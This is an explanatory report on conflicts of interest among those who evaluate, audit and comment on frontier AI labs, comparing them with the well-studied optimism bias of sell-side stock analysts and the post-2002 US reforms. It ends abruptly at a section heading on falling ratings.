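# Conflicts of interest among those who assess and comment on frontier AI labs

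## Who assesses AI labs, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

Someone has a conflict of interest when others rely on them for an impartial judgement and they stand to gain from a particular answer. The conflict exists whether or not it affects the judgement. A judge whose brother is on trial has a conflict of interest from the start, even if the verdict is fair.

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the information needed to judge the safety of these models is confidential, and some of it takes an expert to interpret, so the public relies on assessors and commentators. Assessors are outside parties that test, audit or rank a lab or its models. Commentators are analysts, journalists, newsletter writers, academics and forecasters who publish opinions on labs without formally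 assessing them. Many people in both groups depend on the labs for money, information or future work. Stock analysts, auditors and credit rating agencies have long depended on the companies they judge in similar ways, and researchers have studied them for decades.

### Having a conflict, being biased and being wrong

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter on doctors and medical researchers, distinguishes a primary interest, such as patients' welfare or sound research, from secondary interests, such as income, promotion or favours to friends. Secondary interests are usually legitimate. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment or actions regarding the primary one, whether or not it ever does.

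Suppose a lab pays an outside firm to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the firm reports that it could not. The payment gives the firm a conflict of interest. The firm is biased if its reports favour the lab more than the reports of testers with nothing at stake do. The firm is wrong if the model could help. A tester with no conflict and no bias might make the same mistake, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability more easily than they can rule one out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the harm a system could do.

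It is hard to tell from one judgement whether an assessor is biased, because a judgement can also be wrong through bad luck or weak methods. Over many judgements, random errors tend to cancel out, but any consistent error in one direction remains. Researchers look for bias by comparing a long run of judgements with what later happened, or with the judgements of people who had no stake. Optimism bias is a consistent error in favour of the company being judged.

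The National Academies reject two common defenses against a charge of conflict of interest: that money would never sway the person accused, and that critics should look at the work and ignore the funding. Outsiders can rarely establish someone's motives, and trying to would be intrusive. Most of the people the work affects cannot check it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side, and the more discretion a professional has, the more easily a secondary interest can influence the decision. AI testing involves many such decisions. Brundage and colleagues report that the criteria for passing or failing an evaluation are often implicit.

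Economists tend to start from a different definition. In *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions*, Mehran and Stulz (2006) count as a conflict any situation in which one party to a transaction could gain directly by doing something that hurts the other. They reject a narrower definition, under which a conflict arises when a fiduciary (someone legally obliged to put another's interests first, such as a trustee) actually exploits the position. They object that this assumes everyone with an incentive to misbehave will do so. They also reject definitions that require a "position of trust", since it is often unclear who holds one.

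Under the narrow definition, almost no one who assesses or comments on AI labs would have a conflict of interest, because few evaluators and hardly any commentators owe the public a fiduciary duty. The broad definition also misses some cases because it requires a transaction, and someone who reads a free safety report has no transaction with the people who wrote it. A definition based on reliance covers those cases.

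Mehran and Stulz then explain why a conflict may hurt nobody. A bank that cares about its reputation may keep its own conflicts in check, and customers who expect slanted advice can discount it. This is a fair point, but discounting only works for readers who know that a conflict exists and roughly how strong it is. A professional fund manager may know this, but a newspaper reader usually does not. Mehran and Stulz note that a disclosure buried in an analyst's report will not fit into a 30-second news summary.

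### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence in fact, a state of mind in which the auditor decides without bias, from independence in appearance, which depends on how an informed observer would see the auditor's circumstances. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which took effect in February 2001, includes both tests. An auditor fails the appearance test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would doubt the auditor's ability to judge impartially. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) has a similar test, in which the observer need not be an accountant but must know enough to weigh the evidence.

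Appearance matters partly because a regulator cannot see a person's state of mind and has to infer it from outward facts. The SEC adds that investors get little confidence from an audit they do not believe, even if it is accurate.

The National Academies are wary of the related terms "actual" and "perceived" conflicts. The terms imply that a conflict becomes real only once someone gives in to it, and they let uninformed suspicion count as a charge. The SEC's test mostly avoids these problems because it relies on the judgment of an observer who knows the facts. Under that test, a critic's hunch that an evaluator is too friendly with a lab would not be enough to establish a conflict, but a contract that let the lab veto publication probably would.

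The opposite danger is to fix the appearance and leave the substance alone. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that the US accounting profession often responded to scandals this way. The SEC (2022) has also warned auditors against treating independence as a checklist, since an auditor can avoid every listed prohibition and still fail the general test. With AI labs, outsiders often lack the facts needed to apply either test. Labs usually hire evaluators under confidential contracts, and according to Brundage and colleagues, some published safety documents do not name the evaluators.

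### Who judges the labs

Evaluators test models for capabilities, risks or the strength of safeguards. Non-profits such as METR and commercial firms such as Irregular do this work, mostly on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on models' tendency to deceive. Their results appear in their own reports or in system cards, the documents that labs publish about new models. Labs use the findings to fix problems, and policymakers and customers use them to judge labs' safety claims. Philanthropy and payments from labs fund the work. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put the field's specialist capacity, including government institutes, at only a few hundred full-time staff. Many of them have a stake in the auditing they recommend, because they work at organisations that could win business from it.

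Taxpayer-funded government institutes also test models, sometimes before release. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ministers and officials rely on their findings, and labs have used them to correct some faults before launch. Most government testers publish little about individual assessments, though the UK institute publishes more than others.

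Audit firms check a company's claims and practices against set criteria and state a conclusion that others rely on. In finance, US law requires listed companies to hire and pay outside auditors. The auditor may issue a clean opinion, add explanations or qualifications, or conclude that the accounts are not fairly presented. Investors, lenders, employees and business partners use the result. This arrangement, in which the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor, is called auditee-pays, or issuer-pays in credit ratings. Safety audits of labs are much newer. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, and named specialist evaluators, law firms, accounting firms and security testers as possible providers. They also pointed to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code whose signatories must undergo independent external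 evaluations if they can find qualified assessors.

Benchmark makers produce standard sets of questions or tasks, and often publicly rank models by their scores. Labs quote the scores when they launch a model, and buyers and journalists use them to compare products. Universities, grant-makers, investors and sometimes labs pay for the work. Labs can also be research partners. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an OpenAI manager describes the company's collaboration with a Stanford centre on the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a large benchmark. A few groups, such as SaferAI, grade the labs' safety policies instead of their models.

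Financial analysts value companies. The most visible are sell-side analysts, who work for banks or brokers and publish forecasts and buy or sell recommendations for clients. Their main readers used to be large investors, who could have done the analysis themselves. Mehran and Stulz observe that these investors do not pay for the research directly. The bank or broker funds it with income from trading and from services to companies. Since the 1990s, small investors have seen more of this research, and they are far less able to check it.

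Commentators produce articles, newsletters, podcasts and forecasts. Their funding comes from subscribers, advertisers, sponsors, universities or donors, depending on the outlet. Their main audience is the general public, but their work also reaches the people who carry out formal assessments. Brundage and colleagues list press coverage and outside analysis among the material an auditor of a lab should consider.

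### How a conflict can bend a judgement

The most obvious conflict of interest arises when a lab pays its assessor. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, and they also worry about assessors getting too much of their income from any one client. Other professions often set that threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few labs that a specialist AI auditor could find it hard to stay below either figure.

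The prospect of future business can matter more than the current fee, because a fixed fee is paid whatever the report concludes, while the next contract may depend on the conclusion. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that third-party evaluators who need a steady flow of work from labs have a reason to produce favourable assessments. Bank analysts face a similar conflict when they assess a company whose share sale their bank hopes to underwrite (organise and find buyers for).

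Access dependence is reliance on the assessed company's goodwill for information, early models or computing resources. Labs submit to most testing voluntarily and can decline to invite an evaluator back, so even an evaluator that receives no payment may soften a finding to keep its access to the next model. Journalists who need interviews face similar pressure.

An assessor who owns shares in a lab has a conflict of interest, since a favorable assessment can raise their value. Many AI experts hold equity in labs, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors. They propose barring lead auditors from holding direct stakes in the lab they audit and requiring everyone else to disclose theirs. If the lab is privately held, even those willing to sell their shares may be unable to do so for a while.

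Career hopes can also create a conflict of interest, because an evaluator who would like to work at a lab one day has a reason not to annoy it. In auditing, the SEC noted more than two decades ago that clients were increasingly hiring people from their audit firms for senior posts.

Personal ties and shared beliefs are the hardest to define. IESBA lists a "familiarity threat", in which a long or close relationship makes an accountant too sympathetic to a client. The Association of Health Care Journalists' glossary entry *Conflict of interest* counts ideological interests as well as financial ones. But anyone who knows a subject well has opinions about it, so a strict rule against opinions would disqualify every expert. The National Academies accept that non-financial interests can corrupt judgement, but concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate.

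IESBA also names self-review, which can accompany any of these routes. It occurs, for example, when an assessor grades safeguards it helped a lab design.

Conflicts of interest can also favour criticism. An evaluator whose donors worry about AI catastrophe may find it easier to get funding for alarming results, and a commentator with a sceptical audience has a reason to please it. The table gives examples of where each route could arise, not instances of actual bias.

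| Assessor or commentator | Fees | Future business | Access | Ownership | Careers | Ties and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Labs pay for some tests | Repeat contracts | Early models, internal documents | Staff with lab shares | Jobs at labs | Former colleagues, views on AI risk |
| Government institutes | Public money, so little exposure | Little exposure | Voluntary testing before release | Staff investments | Better-paid jobs at labs | Wish to support national industry |
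| Audit firms | Client pays for the audit | Renewal, consulting work | Records and staff that the client controls | Auditors' or relatives' shares | Senior posts at clients | Long client relationships |
| Benchmark makers | Lab grants or contracts | Further funding | Early models, free computing | Staff or investors with stakes | Research jobs at labs | Shared research community |
| Sell-side analysts | Employer's fees from the company | Underwriting work | Meetings with management | Personal or employer holdings | Jobs at companies covered | Enthusiasm for the sector |
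| Commentators | Sponsorship, speaking fees | Advertising, consulting | Interviews, early products | Personal investments | Jobs at labs | Friends at labs, public positions |

### Lying, leaning and selection

An assessor may distort a verdict on purpose. Around 2000, the press reported on analysts who recommended shares while selling their own holdings of them. This looks dishonest, although Mehran and Stulz point out that such a sale might be ordinary portfolio rebalancing.

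Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the smaller part of the problem. They use the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressures that most professionals do not notice. An auditor gives a client the benefit of the doubt on one small matter, then on a slightly larger one, and each decision feels justified. Moore and Loewenstein's explanation is that self-interest works automatically, often outside awareness, while working out one's professional duty takes deliberate thought. If they are right, an evaluator's sincere assurance that they are impartial is weak evidence that they are, and threats of punishment will have little effect on people who believe they are already being fair.

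Selection can bias the published record even when nobody changes their judgement. Suppose ten analysts honestly value a company at $10 billion, $20 billion and so on up to $100 billion, for an average of $55 billion. If the four most pessimistic write about another company they like better, the average of the remaining six is $75 billion, even though nobody paid them for their valuations. A lab could get a similar result by inviting back only the evaluators whose earlier reports it liked, without asking any of them to change what they write.

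## How biased were stock analysts, and why?

In the 1990s, analysts at US banks and brokers hardly ever told investors to sell. For *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) gathered 360 ratings of newly listed companies, and only three were "sell". This alone doesn't prove bias, because analysts who were pessimistic about a company may have written about other companies instead. Researchers therefore compared analysts who stood to gain from a favourable rating with analysts who had less at stake.

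### Comparing underwriters with other brokers

Michaely and Womack studied 391 initial public offerings (a company's first sale of shares to the public) in the US in 1990 and 1991. The bank that ran each offering, called the lead underwriter, checked the company's affairs and set the price, and its own analyst often rated the shares afterwards. Such an analyst is called "affiliated" because their employer does business with the company they cover and may want more of it. In the year after the offerings, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 112 new "buy" recommendations and analysts at other brokers issued 102.

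An affiliated analyst may be biased but may also know more, because the underwriter has questioned the company's managers and gone through its accounts. If the extra knowledge matters most, the underwriters' "buy" recommendations should turn out better than other brokers', and share prices should rise more when the recommendations are published. If the wish to please the client matters most, the recommendations should turn out worse, and wary investors should respond less. Later returns can settle the question, but the number of "buy" ratings cannot, because a well-informed underwriter could have excellent grounds for enthusiasm. The table compares average returns with those of similar-sized companies.

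| Period | Lead underwriters' "buy" picks | Other brokers' "buy" picks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to three months later | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| From the recommendation to one year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year the underwriters' picks were 18 percentage points behind, or about 15 once the researchers allowed for company size, industry and timing. That is hard to explain if the underwriters had better information. The estimate is rough because new companies' returns vary widely and the sample is small. The data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 3 to 34 points. The underwriters' picks also rose less around the announcement, but that could be due to chance. Underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had been falling, while other analysts tended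 to recommend shares that had been rising (first row).

The paper also gives a much larger figure, a gap in returns of more than 50 percentage points over two years between companies that only their underwriter recommended and companies that only outsiders recommended. This figure is a poor guide to the cost of following bad advice because it starts from the day of the offering and so includes gains that came before anyone recommended the shares.

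Michaely and Womack tested whether underwriters simply employed worse analysts by comparing how each of 14 large banks rated its own clients and other banks' clients. At 12 of them, "buy" recommendations did better when another bank had run the offering, so these banks could evidently pick good shares when the company was not their client.

The comparison does not rule out two innocent explanations. A company may hire whichever bank thinks most highly of it, so the winning bank's analyst was enthusiastic from the start. Or an analyst who helped to sell a share at $18 may find it hard to believe that $14 is not a bargain. The researchers described their results to 26 finance professionals and asked whether sincere over-enthusiasm of the first kind or a deliberate lowering of standards explained them better. Twenty-three chose deliberate lowering, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers.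 The poll is evidence of what insiders thought of their own trade, but they had no direct knowledge of the analysts' motives either.

An analyst's reason for being biased makes little difference to an investor who lost money. It matters more to anyone designing a remedy, because a ban on pressuring analysts would not reduce bias among those who sincerely admire the client.

### Investment banking revenue

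Analysts who helped their banks bring in underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who did not, according to Michaely and Womack. They also quote an internal Morgan Stanley memo, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992, proposing a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied listed companies that were selling more shares, starting with a sample of 2,400 sales between 1989 and 1994. They paired each affiliated analyst with an unaffiliated one who had rated the same company within 60 days, so the affiliated analysts could not seem more optimistic merely because they covered better companies. Before the sale, 47% of the lead underwriters' ratings were "strong buy", compared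 with 37% of the unaffiliated analysts' ratings. Under 1% of the lead underwriters' ratings were "sell" or "strong sell", compared with nearly 6% of the unaffiliated analysts' ratings.

Analysts at lead underwriters and the other analysts made almost identical forecasts of the current year's earnings, and their forecasts of five-year growth differed only slightly, at 21.3% and 20.7% a year. Lin and McNichols noticed that the groups disagreed most where outcomes are hardest to check. Anyone can check a forecast of this year's earnings within months, but a "buy" rating often has no time limit or stated return, so it is difficult to say when it has failed.

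Lin and McNichols also found that affiliated analysts' "buy" ratings did no worse afterwards than unaffiliated ones, which seems to contradict the earlier result. Differences between the two studies may explain this. Lin and McNichols followed a rating only while it remained in force, and for a year at most. They also compared ratings across the same set of companies, which they acknowledge leaves out differences in skill at choosing shares. And outsiders can judge companies with a trading history more easily than new ones, so a biased analyst has less room to mislead.

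Investors made some allowance for the conflict, apparently taking a "hold" from a lead underwriter's analyst to mean "sell". The share price fell about 2 percentage points further over three days after such a "hold" than after one from an unaffiliated analyst.

The pattern also appeared in Europe. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* found that underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about client companies than about the other companies they covered, and that no single country drove the result. Unlike in the American study, the bias appeared in earnings forecasts as well as in ratings.

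Comparing analysts whose employers do business with a company to those whose employers don't leaves open whether the relationship made the analysts more favorable or the company chose a bank whose analysts already favored it. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, avoided this problem by measuring the share of each employer's total revenue that came from investment banking, which an individual analyst can do little to change. They matched this share to 110,493 recommendations made by 4,089 analysts between 1994 and 2003. Analysts at firms that relied more on investment banking gave higher ratings, but the effect was small. A 12-percentage-point increase in banking's share of revenue (one standard deviation) raised the chance of an above-consensus rating by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of about 26%. The effect was larger during the stock market bubble of the late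 1990s.

The number is small partly because the method averages over everything an analyst covers, including companies that were never likely to hire the bank. Pressure over a few important clients would barely change that average. Agrawal and Chen also found that share prices rose less after upgrades from more conflicted analysts, and that the degree of conflict did not predict how the shares performed over the following year. They conclude that the market as a whole discounted the bias.

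### Trading commissions and the bank's own funds

A broker with no investment bank still earns a commission whenever a customer trades, and an optimistic analyst tends to bring in more trade than a pessimistic one. Anyone with money can act on a "buy" recommendation, but a "sell" is mostly useful to people who already own the share. Others would have to sell it short, which is the costly practice of selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Agrawal and Chen report that short sales made up only about 10% of trading on the New York Stock Exchange from 1994 to 2001.

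Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) compared securities firms with different sources of income. According to Agrawal and Chen's summary, analysts at firms with both an investment bank and a brokerage were less optimistic than analysts at brokers with no investment bank. One would expect the opposite if underwriting were the main problem. Cowen and colleagues argued that the drive to generate trades mattered more than underwriting. They reported that brokers without investment banks usually judged analysts only on the volume of trading in the shares they covered.

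Agrawal and Chen's own figures suggest the opposite. In their data, a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's reliance on commissions raised the chance of an above-consensus rating by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Employer size may explain part of the disagreement. Firms with investment banks are often large, and Agrawal and Chen found that analysts at large firms gave lower ratings, other things being equal.

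*Broker Trading Volume* (Lehmer, Lourie and Shanthikumar, 2019) provides more direct evidence. It uses daily trading figures for 18 large US brokers from 2011 to 2015, well after a 2003 settlement with regulators forced big Wall Street firms to separate research from investment banking. When an analyst published a more optimistic earnings forecast, the analyst's broker handled a larger share of the trading in that company over the next few days. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of optimism raised the broker's share by 1.1% of its average level. The same move in accuracy raised it by 1.3%, so brokers also gained from getting forecasts right.

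However, accuracy takes more work than optimism. Analysts whose optimism had brought in trades one year became more optimistic the next, while those whose accuracy had brought in trades did not become more accurate. Lehmer and colleagues also found that when analysts changed employers, the trading they generated tended to move with them, and that analysts who generated little were more likely to end up at a smaller or less prestigious firm. Brokers therefore had a commercial reason to value optimism even when they expected no underwriting fee.

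Many banks also ran mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it in shares. A favourable rating can raise the price of shares that the funds already hold. *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism* (Mola and Guidolin, 2007), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covers 154 research departments and 4,121 stocks from 1995 to 2003. Analysts were 32% more likely to give a stock a favourable rating if their employer's funds held it. When the funds raised a stock's weight in their portfolios by 1%, the probability of a "strong buy" rose by 16%.

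On average, these ratings were reasonable advice. Shares that affiliated analysts rated "strong buy" later returned 15.9% a year, against 12.0% for those that other analysts rated "strong buy". After negative ratings, shares returned 5.8% a year for affiliated analysts and 9.0% for others. Low returns after a "sell" rating suggest the rating was right, though Mola and Guidolin interpret them as evidence that affiliated analysts' negative ratings were less useful. The returns fit better with the view that affiliated analysts knew the companies well but were slow to criticise them in public, since an analyst can be both better informed and more biased than a rival. Mola and Guidolin also cite Irvine, Simko and Nathan, who found that analysts forecast earnings more accurately for companies their employer's funds held.

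### Access to management and careers

*Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research* (Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues, 2005) lists several researchers, including Lim (2001), who argue that stock analysts bias their published views upwards to keep their access to managers. There is some evidence that analysts risked losing this access. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) cites Chen and Matsumoto (2006) and an earlier paper for the finding that managers complained to analysts about low ratings and "froze out" those who gave them.

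Giving in to this form of access dependence could make an analyst more accurate. For example, a blunt analyst whom managers avoid might make forecasts that are right on average but typically miss by 10%. A friendlier rival might always aim 2% too high but learn enough from managers to cut the random part of the error to 5%. The rival's typical miss, counting both parts, would be about 5.4%. An investor who wanted the smallest error would choose the biased rival, and one who knew the size of the bias could subtract it and reduce the typical miss to 5%.

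The influence of analysts' wish for access to managers is harder to measure than that of underwriting, because private phone calls leave no public record. Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) point out that many studies relied on indirect signs of access, such as how near the analyst worked to the company or whether the analyst and managers had gone to the same university. They list Chen and Matsumoto among those who used the analyst's optimism as the sign. That approach can show whether flattering analysts later had better information, but not how much of their optimism came from a wish for access. There is good reason to believe that the pressure existed, but no firm estimate of its size.

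Employers could reward optimism even when no particular client was involved. Lehmer and colleagues report that Hong and Kubik (2003), who studied analysts' moves between employers, found that analysts who made optimistic forecasts were more likely to advance than equally accurate colleagues. Ljungqvist and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that analysts with a reputation for accuracy were more likely to get jobs at the most prestigious banks. If employers kept promoting the more optimistic of two equally accurate analysts, senior analysts would become more optimistic as a group even if nobody ever changed a forecast to please a boss.

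### Telling sincere optimism from deliberate distortion

Malmendier and Shanthikumar inferred analysts' motives by comparing two judgements that analysts publish about the same company, a recommendation and an earnings forecast. An analyst who truly expects the company to do well should be upbeat in both, while one who is trying to please has more reason to inflate the recommendation than the forecast.

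Managers like a "buy" rating, but shortly before they announce results they prefer a low forecast that the company can beat. Investors also treat recommendations and forecasts differently. Large investors pay close attention to forecasts but already discount recommendations, so an inflated recommendation does little harm to an analyst's reputation with them. Small investors tend to take a "buy" at face value and make much less use of forecasts. An analyst who wants to please everyone will therefore give a glowing recommendation and a restrained forecast.

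The averages fit this account. In US data up to 2008, 63% of affiliated analysts' recommendations were "buy" or "strong buy", against 54% for unaffiliated analysts. Affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts were no higher, and if anything slightly lower. Because averages can mix different kinds of analyst and company, Malmendier and Shanthikumar limited a further comparison to companies that had recently sold shares, and to analysts who were affiliated with some companies and unaffiliated with others. They paired each recommendation with a forecast that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day, and measured how far each was from the consensus.

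Among analysts with no affiliation to a company, more favourable recommendations came with forecasts that were about the same or slightly higher, but among affiliated analysts they came with lower forecasts. When an affiliated analyst's recommendation was one standard deviation more optimistic, the forecast was 59% more pessimistic, measured against affiliated analysts' average pessimism. The statistical support is moderate, with the main result passing the usual 5% threshold on a one-sided test.

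Affiliated analysts in this sample forecast lower long-term growth than unaffiliated ones, which counts against the explanation that they honestly expected a poor year followed by a bright future. (Lin and McNichols had found slightly higher forecasts from affiliated analysts in the early 1990s.) The timing of changes is also suspicious, because affiliated analysts waited 36 days longer than unaffiliated ones before changing a "buy" or "strong buy", yet updated their forecasts just as quickly.

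Malmendier and Shanthikumar conclude that affiliated analysts knew they were being too positive. Their results are in tension with Moore and colleagues' argument that most professionals do not notice their own bias, but do not refute it. People can hold inconsistent views without realising it, particularly if they think of a forecast as a calculation and a recommendation as a judgement. Still, the results make enthusiasm alone a poor explanation for what affiliated analysts did.

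The researchers then turned the difference between the two judgements into a score for each pair, with a positive score indicating strategic distortion. About 56% of the pairs scored above zero, and the researchers describe distortion as widespread. But the median score was only 0.02, and random noise would put about half the pairs above zero even if every analyst were honest.

Repeated positive scores are better evidence of bias. An analyst with a positive score for a company had a 62% chance of another the next time, compared with 49% for an analyst without one. Counting old recommendations that analysts had left in place changed the figures to 75% and 34%. Unaffiliated analysts with a positive score were as likely to repeat it as affiliated ones. Some of them may have had a lasting and sincere reason to like a share despite modest earnings. Others may have been influenced by commissions,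 access or hopes of future business, none of which appears in a list of underwriters.

### Evidence that the bias had limits

Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, in *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, examined 16,625 US share and bond offerings between December 1993 and June 2002. After allowing for analysts' career concerns, they found no evidence that aggressive recommendations or upgrades improved a bank's chance of being chosen as underwriter, and some evidence that they reduced it. A company selling shares needs investors to believe its bank, and they are less likely to believe an analyst who praises everything. Agrawal and Chen mention one exception from the same team's later work, which found that optimism helped a bank win a secondary role when a commercial bank was leading the deal.

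The finding does not show that the analysts were unbiased. Banks may have kept using optimistic ratings to seek new work even though this failed, or used them to keep existing clients. Those clients were worth keeping, since Lin and McNichols found that a lead underwriter led about 65% of the same company's later offerings. The finding also weakens the most innocent explanation for affiliated analysts' optimism, which is that companies picked the banks that admired them most. If they had, optimistic ratings should have gone together with winning the work.

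Large professional investors also restrained analysts' bias. They vote in an annual magazine poll of the best analysts, which affects analysts' pay, and they choose which brokers receive their trades. In a 2005 paper, Ljungqvist and colleagues studied 6,337 companies that analysts at the 16 largest underwriting banks covered between 1994 and 2000. Ratings were higher where the bank had an existing relationship with the company, and at banks with bigger brokerage arms. But they were lower, relative to the consensus, for companies owned mostly by institutions such as pension funds. Analysts also forecast those companies' earnings more accurately and reacted faster to severe falls in their share prices. Analysts seem to have been more careful when their work was watched by knowledgeable investors who had some power over their careers.

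This restraint was unreliable. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that neither institutional ownership nor a high place in the magazine poll predicted less two-tongued behaviour. Mola and Guidolin found that from 1999 to 2001, star analysts were the most optimistic about shares held by their employers' funds. Analysts have reason to protect a good reputation, but it also makes their favourable ratings more valuable to their employers.

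Some research finds that conflicts were a minor influence on ratings. *An Empirical Model of Stock Analysts Recommendations* (Bajari and Krainer) modelled ratings of the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index from 1998 to 2003, allowing for investment banking ties and for analysts' tendency to follow one another. It found that publicly available information influenced ratings most. These companies were among the most closely watched in the world, so analysts had little private knowledge they could use to justify a biased rating.

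Independence did not guarantee better work, either. Agrawal and Chen report that Jacob, Rock and Weber (2008) found investment banks' short-term earnings forecasts to be more accurate and less optimistic than those of independent research firms, which had no banking business to protect. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) found that investors did worse following the banks' upgrades than following those of firms without banking business, but better following the banks' downgrades. Large banks could afford more staff and better data, while a small independent firm may be free of one conflict but lack the resources to get the answer right.

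### Why researchers could measure the bias

These studies were possible because analysts left an unusually good record. Commercial databases stored each recommendation with its date, the company, the broker and usually the analyst's name. One of them, I/B/E/S, held 181,942 recommendations by 6,287 analysts from 1994 to 2000 on non-financial companies alone. Public filings showed which bank had underwritten which offering. Several analysts usually covered the same company, so researchers could compare their ratings. They could also check analysts' judgments against share prices and companies' published earnings, which the analysts did not control.

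Most of these studies, however, compare conflicted analysts with other analysts, who also wanted commissions, access and perhaps the next underwriting job. In the data that Ljungqvist and colleagues used, two-thirds of all recommendations were "buy" or "strong buy" and only 3% were negative. Subtracting the consensus removes any optimism that all analysts share, so the measured gaps probably understate the total. The data also did not establish analysts' motives. Lehmer and colleagues write that proving a conflict has influenced a particular analyst is "almost impossible".

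There is no comparable record for those who assess AI labs. There are far fewer evaluations than stock ratings, each tends to use its own methods, and often only one outside group has tested a given model for a given danger. Evaluations also can't be checked against an outcome like next year's share price. If an evaluator reports that a model is safe and no disaster follows, the evaluator may have been right, or the danger may have been real and nobody exploited it.

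## Did separating research from investment banking work?

Between 2002 and 2005, US regulators tried to separate stock analysts from the investment bankers at the same firm. Analysts' ratings became less favourable. At the twelve banks that regulators punished, analysts' extra optimism about their own bank's clients shrank by as much as 81% and eventually disappeared. That optimism stayed strong at other large banks, which had to follow new industry-wide rules but were not punished.

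### What the banks were accused of

In April 2002 New York's attorney general took action against Merrill Lynch, and state and federal regulators then jointly investigated other large firms. According to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the regulators alleged that bankers helped to evaluate analysts, which affected the analysts' pay, and influenced whether analysts would start or continue covering a client. They also alleged that analysts joined bankers in sales presentations to companies, where the bankers implicitly promised favourable research.

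The SEC accused Merrill Lynch of publishing reports on five internet companies that contradicted its analysts' negative private views, according to a summary of the complaint in a court-records database at NYU (2025). The private remarks suggest that some published ratings were insincere, although Merrill settled without a trial.

One of the best-documented cases of banks offering coverage in return for the job of running a share sale came after the reforms. The retailer Toys "R" Us invited ten banks to compete for a role in a planned offering. It asked each bank's analyst to present separately, so that it could see whether the analyst's valuation matched the bankers'. In December 2014 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, fined the ten banks a total of $43.5 million for using analysts to solicit the business and for offering favourable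 coverage.

Economists disagree about how much biased analyst ratings cost investors. GAO cites De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), who found that wealth moved from individual to institutional investors while the punished banks' analysts were allegedly issuing biased ratings. It also cites the economist Erik Sirri, who argued that regulators never clearly connected the conflicts to investors' losses.

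### What the rules required

The first rules came from the industry's two self-regulatory bodies at the time, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). In May 2002 the SEC approved NASD Rule 2711 and a matching change to NYSE Rule 472, which together covered brokers across the industry. Firms had to disclose their conflicts prominently and publish what percentage of their ratings were "buy", "hold" and "sell".

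Section 501 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, required regulators to go further. In 2003 they added bans on retaliation against analysts and on analysts pitching for investment banking business. The SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification, also from 2003, required analysts to certify that their reports reflected their personal views and to disclose any payment connected with those views.

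Ten banks signed the Global Research Analyst Settlement in April 2003, and two more settled on much the same terms in 2004. Together they paid more than $1.4 billion in penalties and other sums, and they had to follow the settlement's terms as well as the industry rules.

| Issue | Industry rules, for all brokers | Settlement, for 12 banks |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A committee without bankers approved analysts' pay and had to ignore their contribution to banking business | Bankers had no input, and pay depended significantly on the accuracy of research |
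| Reporting lines | Bankers could not supervise analysts | Separate units, reporting lines and physical space |
| Contact with bankers | Bankers could check drafts for factual errors only | No contact about research or banking business, apart from listed exceptions |
| Choice of companies to cover | No equivalent rule | Bankers had no say |
| Research budget | No equivalent rule | Senior managers set it without bankers' input |
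| Quiet periods | Banks managing a company's first share sale could not publish research on it for 40 days afterwards | None |
| Retaliation | Firms could not punish analysts for unfavourable research on banking clients | None |
| Independent research | None | Banks provided customers with other firms' research, in most cases until July 2009 |

Exceptions to the ban on contact required a chaperone. A banker who wanted an analyst's opinion of a possible deal had to ask through the head of research or with a lawyer or compliance officer present. Even then, the banker could not ask the analyst to suggest companies that might want a deal.

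The quiet period stopped a bank from supporting the price of newly sold shares by quickly issuing a "buy" rating. About $430 million of the settlement money paid for independent research, which gave customers a second opinion from a firm with no banking business to protect.

The settlement left one link between analysts' pay and banking in place. Bankers could not influence an analyst's bonus, and the bonus could not be based directly on banking revenue, but it could depend on the whole firm's results. At many firms, banking was a large part of those results. State regulators and institutional investors told GAO that analysts knew this, and knew that a negative rating could reduce their pay.

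### Ratings fell, but so did the market

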